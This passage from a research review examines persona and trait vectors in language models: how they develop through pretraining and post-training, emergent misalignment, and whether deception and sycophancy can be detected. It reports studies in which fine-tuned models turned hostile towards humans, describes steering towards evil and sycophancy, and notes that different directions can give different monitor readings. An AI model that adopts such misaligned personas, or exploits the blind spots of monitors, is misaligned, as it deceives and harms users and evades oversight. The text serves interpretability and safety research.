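Steering toward evil had nearly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits appear earlier if they are common in the training text and simple to express. Part of the gap may come from the weaker steering they used for humour. The difference in timing is also only modest evidence that the traits are separate, since a judge might require more skill to count a response as humorous than to count one as threatening.

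Researchers took persona vectors from the base model, applied them to the model after each stage of post-training, and measured how much they raised the trait scores. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the effect only for impoliteness, probably because the example conversations were polite. The effects for evil and sycophancy did not fall until preference optimisation, which taught the model to avoid harmful content. Reinforcement learning reduced them slightly further.

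Supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to push towards rudeness but not towards evil, which suggests that these traits do not all lie on one axis. The directions for evil and impoliteness had moved in parallel during pretraining, so two directions can develop together and still respond differently to later training.

The steering effects for evil, sycophancy and humour rose after supervised fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. That can't explain a rise in the tests with base-model vectors, because those vectors were the same before and after fine-tuning. The test format is another possible cause, since the base model continued stories about Alex while the later models answered in a chat. All these results concern how easily steering produces a trait, which may differ from how often the model shows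 it unprompted.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between the stages in models' behaviour in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They had models answer questions as people with particular attributes, such as a high or low tolerance for risk. They measured how much each of 57 attributes changed the answers before and after training, then tested whether multiplying all the earlier effects by the same number would give the later ones.

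| Model | Error left after supervised fine-tuning | Error left after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo-3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |

The percentages compare the error of the single multiplier with the error of assuming that training changed nothing. In OLMo-3, the multiplier barely reduced the error for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened most effects but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of question. It worked much better for DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe post-training as adjusting the volume of existing personas. On this evidence, DPO comes close to scaling every effect by the same amount, while supervised fine-tuning changes different effects by different amounts. The evidence is indirect, because the attributes describe people the model imitates rather than the assistant's own character.

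### Replication in a second model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study with Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so they could not use it to confirm the 0.22% figure. Usable vectors already existed at that checkpoint, and their directions changed less afterwards than in OLMo-3, as expected when measurements start later in pretraining.

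Vectors from the base model generally steered the finished Apertus assistant too, and post-training reduced their effects less than in OLMo-3. Humour was easier to steer. The main exception was evil, for which vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The steering strength was lower for evil (0.3 times the typical activation length) than for sycophancy (0.5) or impoliteness (0.7), so stronger steering might have revealed an effect. But evil vectors from later in training did work at the same strength. Trait directions therefore form early in both models, but how well they persist through post-training depends on the model and the trait.

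### The Assistant Axis in base models

Lu and colleagues looked for their persona space in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. They ran the base model on the answers that the assistant version had written in its 275 roles and repeated the principal component analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the assistant version. The default assistant's answers again lay at one end of the first component.

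At least three axes of variation, including the one related to the assistant, seem to exist before post-training. The base model did not write any of the answers, so the results show only that it distinguishes a ghost's words from a consultant's in much the same way as the assistant version does. They do not show that it would play either role similarly.

The vectors for individual roles matched even more closely, with similarities above 0.99. These figures may overstate the match, because all role vectors are averages of activations on ordinary prose and probably have a lot in common. Suppose each vector consists of a shared part of length 10 and a role-specific part of length 1. Even if the role-specific parts in the two models were at right angles, the similarity would be 100/101, or about 0.99. The principal components are better evidence, because the analysis subtracts the average role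 vector first.

Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. They gave each model the start of a self-description, such as "My job is to", and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose.

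When the text began "I would describe myself as", the same push made agreeable traits, such as being friendly or kind, more common in both models' completions. Extraverted and neurotic traits became less common in Gemma's completions, while traits related to openness became less common in Llama's. The Assistant Axis therefore seems to combine several traits, and the mix varies by model.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining data and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. The steering results support the first claim, but they do not show how prominent the axis would be in a base model if one looked for it without using the assistant version.

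### The persona selection model

To explain these findings, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters because predicting text by and about people requires some ability to simulate them. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. The paper credits the general idea to earlier writers.

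More formally, the persona selection model treats a base model as having a probability distribution over characters. Each training example is evidence about which character the Assistant is. Written as Bayes' rule, the update is

$$P(k \mid x, y) \propto P(k)\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

where *k* is a character, *x* is a prompt and *y* is the answer in the training data. Characters who would probably give that answer become more likely, and the others become less likely.

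Suppose there are only three characters: a considerate helper, a blunt helper and a polite manipulator. The first training example is a polite answer, which they would give with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, respectively. The second is a choice of a harmless answer over a harmful one, which they would make with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3.

| Character | At first | After the polite answer | After the harmless choice |
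|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate helper | 40% | 59% | 73% |
| Blunt helper | 40% | 12% | 15% |
| Polite manipulator | 20% | 29% | 12% |

The polite answer makes bluntness much less likely but malice more likely. Malice becomes less likely only after the harmless choice. This resembles the order of events in OLMo-3, so traits can change separately even when the selection is among whole characters. But the persona selection model does not specifically predict this pattern. If all the polite characters had also been kind, the polite answer would have reduced bluntness and malice together. The persona selection model is compatible with one axis or many, depending on which characters the base model has learned.

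Other findings support its claim that post-training builds on what is already there. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers detected emotional content as accurately from base models' activations as from assistants', although post-training rearranged the geometry. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to give a model a desired character from the first token of pretraining. By the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinarily pretrained model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training. The pretraining data had apparently affected which character was available, but the model needed further training to behave like it.

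The evidence for selection has two main weaknesses. First, the theory requires trait directions in the base model, but finding them does not establish it, because post-training could combine existing traits into a character that the base model never simulated. Moskvoretskii and colleagues lean towards this view when they describe the assistant as a particular configuration of traits from pretraining. Second, Marks and colleagues point out that features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much is reused.

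Marks and colleagues cite research that found some features only in post-trained models. Many of these features relate to refusal or to questions about the model's emotions. In one study, features found only after post-training made up less than 1% of the total.

Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a user is about to flip a coin to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's next task is a probability problem (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). When the researchers had the model continue the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Post-training had thus affected what the model wrote as the user, as well as the Assistant's answers. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters,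 and they leave open how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also make a model broadly misaligned, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to express hostility towards humans in unrelated conversations. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The persona selection model can explain this difference, because insecure code is evidence of a malicious author when it is written unasked but not when it is written to teach security. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits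 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also found that four unrelated kinds of training data affected a shared, small set of directions that existed before the fine-tuning. Removing those directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. A small set can still contain several directions, and training can push a model along all of them at once, so the change need not follow a single axis from good to bad. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that such training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened others related to the assistant's identity. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that different training data produced distinct misaligned personas. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is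 Alike*, scored eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could have very different profiles.

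## Whether a trait keeps one direction across contexts and methods

Researchers get a noticeably different vector for a trait when they extract it from a model playing another character or from another kind of text, although the versions often steer the model in similar ways. A label such as "evil" also covers several kinds of behaviour, and the extraction method affects which of them appear. Counting the axes of character assumes that each trait has a definite direction, which this evidence does not fully support.

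### Trait directions in other personas

Researchers usually extract trait vectors from the default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, re-extracted them from models playing other personas. The representation of a trait such as assertiveness depended substantially on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. Vectors that differed more also differed in their steering effects and in how well they detected the trait. A vector from the assistant may therefore work less well as a model moves away from its usual persona, which is when monitoring is most needed.

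A trait could have a clear meaning in every persona without having the same direction in all of them. North is a definite direction everywhere on the Earth's surface except the poles, but in three-dimensional space it changes from place to place. On a globe of radius 1, north at the point (1, 0, 0) on the equator is the direction (0, 0, 1). At 60 degrees north on the same meridian, it is (−0.87, 0, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the first direction.

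In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue that personas lie on a curved surface. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer 40 questions as each of about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters. They averaged the activations for each persona and subtracted those for a neutral prompt. They estimate that the surface has 15 to 23 dimensions, depending on the model and layer.

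To test whether the curvature matters, they compared ways of measuring the distance between personas. Each test case had a reference persona, one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently. The table shows how often each measure placed the similar persona closer:

| Distance measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
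| Straight line, with directions reweighted | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Path along the surface | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Path along the surface, with directions reweighted | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the straight line achieves about two-thirds of the best measure's improvement over chance. All the scores are rather low for an easy test, in which the dissimilar persona was at least three times as far away in behaviour as the similar one. The results suggest some curvature, but straight directions remain a usable approximation.

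### A direction that works in several personas

Some directions do carry over. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied a direction for preference, which is not a character trait but raises the same question. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks and calculated from their choices how much each model valued each task. They then trained a linear probe, a simple regression on the activations, to predict these values, and took the probe's weights as the direction.

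The team trained the probe on the default assistant and tested it on other personas. An evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should also have correlated negatively with the evil persona's. The actual correlation was +0.243. This is still weak, since the probe explained only 6% of the variance in the evil persona's preferences, compared with about 75% for the default assistant's in Gemma.

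Steering carried over much better. When Gemma chose between two tasks, the researchers added the direction at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. Across six personas, this could move the probability of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%.

When the model wrote freely, however, the effect depended on the persona. The same push appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it did not measurably change how evil the default assistant was. The direction seems to represent roughly what the current character favours. It has a similar function in each persona, but testing it only on the assistant would not have revealed that it could amplify evil.

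### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A fixed direction can also give opposite readings at different points in one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and trained a classifier to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones by their activations. They then measured how well the resulting "factuality" direction separated the answers to new questions:

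$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here *φ* is the classifier's score, *a⁺* is the correct answer to question *q*, and *a⁻* is the incorrect one. If the correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, that question contributes 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1, it contributes −2.

When the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples, the margin became negative. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. These directions may have tracked only which answer the model was expected to give, so they trained a new factuality direction on both ordinary and opposite-day examples.

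The new direction also reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it claimed spiritual powers. The reversal affected questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but the margin on basic science questions stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

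The researchers suggest that the model's representations change to suit the role it is playing. If so, the direction might represent what the current character takes to be true. The results show that the same reading can mean different things. Because the researchers held the direction fixed, they did not test whether extracting it again later in the conversation would give a different one.

A lower projection onto the Assistant Axis might mean that the model has moved away from the assistant, or that the axis measures the assistant less well in that context. Lu and colleagues call the assumption that the assistant corresponds to a linear direction "likely flawed".

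### Facets of evil and sycophancy

A trait vector is an average over answers that may express the trait in different ways. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used two existing classifications to examine the answers behind their vectors. For evil, they used Roy Baumeister's four categories: instrumental evil (harm as a means to an end), threatened egotism (wounded pride), idealism and sadism.

For sycophancy, they used three facets from the ELEPHANT benchmark: emotional validation (affirming the user's feelings), indirectness (avoiding a direct response to a problematic view), and acceptance of premise (leaving a questionable assumption unchallenged). Emotional validation was rare in the sycophantic answers, so the resulting vector provides little information about that facet.

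A trait's direction depends on the mix of facets in the answers because the trait's average is a weighted average of the facets. Suppose that, compared with ordinary answers, instrumental evil changes the activations by (1, 0) and sadism changes them by (0, 1). If 80% of the evil answers are instrumental and 20% are sadistic, the vector is (0.8, 0.2). An even mix gives (0.5, 0.5). The cosine similarity between the two "evil" vectors is 0.86, although neither facet's direction has changed.

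Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared three ways of getting base models to produce evil text. One described an evil character and a situation, as in their main experiments. The other two had the model continue a dialogue or a story, with examples to establish the character. In OLMo-3-7B, the evil vectors from any two of these methods had a cosine similarity below 0.5. These vectors for the same trait were less alike than some pairs of vectors for different Big Five traits in other studies.

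The three versions may still have a large part in common. If each pair had a similarity of 0.45, each vector would have a similarity of about 0.80 with the average of all three. This would help to explain why every version raised the evil score in every format:

| Source of the vector | Rise in description test | Rise in dialogue test | Rise in story test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
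| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Story | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

The scale runs from 0 to 100, and all the increases except the 3.7 were statistically significant. The test format made more difference than the source of the vector, and the dialogue vector was not the best at steering dialogue. But in Apertus-8B, each vector worked best in its own format. In stories, the vector from stories scored 21.3 and the one from dialogue 5.3. The parts that the vectors do not share therefore seem to matter more in Apertus.

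The format also affected which kinds of evil appeared. In OLMo-3, instrumental evil was the most common kind with every vector. The description vector produced more threatened egotism than the others, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, the dialogue vector produced more sadism and threatened egotism. The effect of a format in one model therefore does not predict its effect in another.

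Sampling error may account for some of the difference between the vectors. Only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 72% for descriptions. The choice of judge matters much less. When the team replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two versions of each trait vector had a similarity of at least 0.93.

### Changes between tasks and layers

The task can also change how well a vector works. Subbiah and colleagues extracted vectors for writing preferences in one setting, then used them for writing emails and summaries. Many worked less well, especially in summaries. Vectors for second-person narrative and for text organised under headers carried over poorly in both models tested, while the vector for tweet style had a stronger effect than before. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a vector may capture task-specific aspects of a trait.

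A trait has a separate direction at every layer, even within a single answer. Izawa and colleagues found that persona vectors changed sharply between certain layers in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Activations for ordinary text did not change in the same places in Llama, and in Qwen they changed much less than the persona vectors did. This suggests that the sharp changes are at least partly specific to the traits. Comparing directions from different layers can therefore make one trait look like two.

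### Detecting deception and sycophancy

If a direction represents a behaviour in general, it should detect that behaviour in new datasets. Mahadik and Skapars tested this using the contrasting personas described earlier, such as the spin doctor and the whistleblower. They used ten datasets, five for deception and five for sycophancy, and took activations from layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B.

They first scored answers without training on any of these datasets. One score was the projection onto a contrast vector, the average for the harmful personas minus the average for the harmless ones. Others were projections onto the principal components of the persona vectors. The contrast vector and the first component gave the most consistent results. Later components were useful on some datasets and unreliable on others.

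They then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Some probes used the whole activation, and others used only its projections onto the first three components. The three-component probes did better on most pairs of different datasets, but sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. This would be expected if a probe that uses the whole activation learns quirks of its training set that help on that dataset but hurt on others.

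One component was therefore enough for some detection, but it is less clear whether three are better. Mahadik and Skapars measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A linear probe trained on one component can only preserve or reverse the order of the answers, so it adds little to using the projection directly. With three components, training also adjusts their relative weights.

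Comparing one component with three on the same pairs of datasets would settle the matter. For deception, the main text attributes the improvement to the first three components, but the chart's caption attributes it to the first alone.

Sycophancy gives a stronger reason to doubt that one direction is enough. Its five datasets fell into two clusters, and probes that used the whole activation transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Three of the datasets each test a different facet of sycophancy taken from ELEPHANT, so the clusters may reflect different kinds of sycophancy, or they may reflect how the datasets were built. Using the persona components improved transfer between the clusters, which suggests that the clusters have something in common.

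Deception and sycophancy also seem to overlap. Mahadik and Skapars derived components from the deceptive and sycophantic personas together. On many pairs of datasets, probes using these components transferred between the two behaviours better than ordinary probes did. The improvement was largest where the ordinary probes had done badly.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A vector that steers a trait may not be the only one that does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that infinitely many vectors have the same effect, so behaviour alone cannot identify the true direction.

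Their proof uses the same kind of approximation as the earlier account of side effects. There, the matrix *J* converted a small change in activation into changes in trait scores. Here it converts the change into changes in the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. For steering strength *α*,

$$o(h+\alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha Jv$$

where *o* is the list of logits. Suppose there is a vector *n*, other than zero, that has no effect on the logits, so that *Jn* = 0. Then

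$$J(v+n) = Jv + Jn = Jv$$

and *v* and *v* + *n* steer the model in the same way. Any multiple of *n* would also work, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

For example, take a model with three numbers in its activations and four possible tokens:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \\ -1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second column is all zeros, so the second number has no effect on the logits. Let *v* = (1, 0, 0) and *n* = (0, 2, 0). Both *v* and *v* + *n* = (1, 2, 0) change the logits by (2, 1, 0, −1). But *v* + *n* has length √5, so its cosine similarity with *v* is 1/√5, or about 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees.

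### Does such a direction exist?

The proof is valid if *n* exists, but the size of the matrix does not guarantee that it does. If a model had fewer logits than numbers in its activations, some directions would have to leave all the logits unchanged. Language models usually have more logits than numbers in their activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath give typical figures of 50,000 tokens, each with its own logit, and 2,000 to 8,000 numbers per activation. When a matrix has more rows than columns, it is possible for every direction to change at least one logit. In the example, changing one zero in the second column to 0.5 would make *n* affect a logit.

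The vector *n* would also have to work for every prompt, because *J* changes with the prompt. A direction that has no effect on an answer about cooking might have a large effect on one about politics.

To support their assumption, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the effective number of dimensions in two models' activations, which was 57 to 63 for Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 for Qwen2.5-3B, depending on the layer. However, these estimates measure how activations vary between prompts, while the proof depends on how the logits change when the activations are pushed in a given direction. Activations might not vary along a direction between prompts, yet pushing them in that direction could still change the logits strongly. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not prove the connection between the two quantities. The estimates also used only 200 prompts, with one activation per prompt,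 so the method could not have found more than 199 dimensions in any model.

Their main experiment added random vectors at right angles to the steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. Trait scores changed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the added vectors had length 1. If the original vector had length 10, the sum would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it, so one would expect similar behaviour even if every direction affected behaviour.

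A more demanding test added random vectors as long as the original steering vector. They changed the logits 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama, so at least these random directions clearly affect the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But replacing a vector of length *L* with one at right angles to it moves the activation by √2 *L*, while adding a perpendicular vector of that length moves it by only *L*. If a model responded equally to every direction, adding the vector would change the logits about 0.71 (1/√2) times as much as the replacement. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. It was lower in Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68, because Llama's steering vectors had more effect than random vectors of the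 same length.

The cosine similarity between each difference-of-means vector and the first principal component of the same activations ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores from steering with the two differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. This agreement is more interesting because the vectors were so different. It would be convincing if both had moved the scores far from their unsteered values, since two vectors with little effect would also give similar scores.

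Suppose a steering test measures five average trait scores on a fixed set of prompts, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. At least 4,091 independent directions then have no first-order effect on any of the five scores, though pushing along them might alter the text in other ways. Adding one of these directions to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same first-order effect on the scores, so a successful steering test can't single out one vector as the trait's direction.

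### What this means for cosine comparisons

Cosine similarities are still well defined despite this result, because subtracting the average activations always produces the same vector given the same model, layer, prompts and answers. The similarity between the evil and sycophancy vectors computed this way is a fact about the activations, even if other vectors would steer equally well. Sampling error and the choice of prompts still affect it.

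The result makes it harder to infer what two directions do from how similar they are. The account of side effects showed that similar directions can have separate effects. It is also possible for very different directions to have identical effects. For example, if the second number in an activation again has no effect on the output, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0) steer the model in the same way, although their similarity is −0.6. Low similarity between two versions of the evil vector therefore does not show that they work differently.

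Vectors that steer a model alike can also give different readings when used to monitor it. For an activation of (1, 3, 0), the projection onto (1, 0, 0) is 1, while the projection onto (1, 2, 0) is 7/√5, or about 3.1. A steering test could not distinguish these two vectors, but one might trigger a monitor's alarm when the other did not. A direction meant for detection needs to be tested on detection, in the personas and conversations where people will rely on it.
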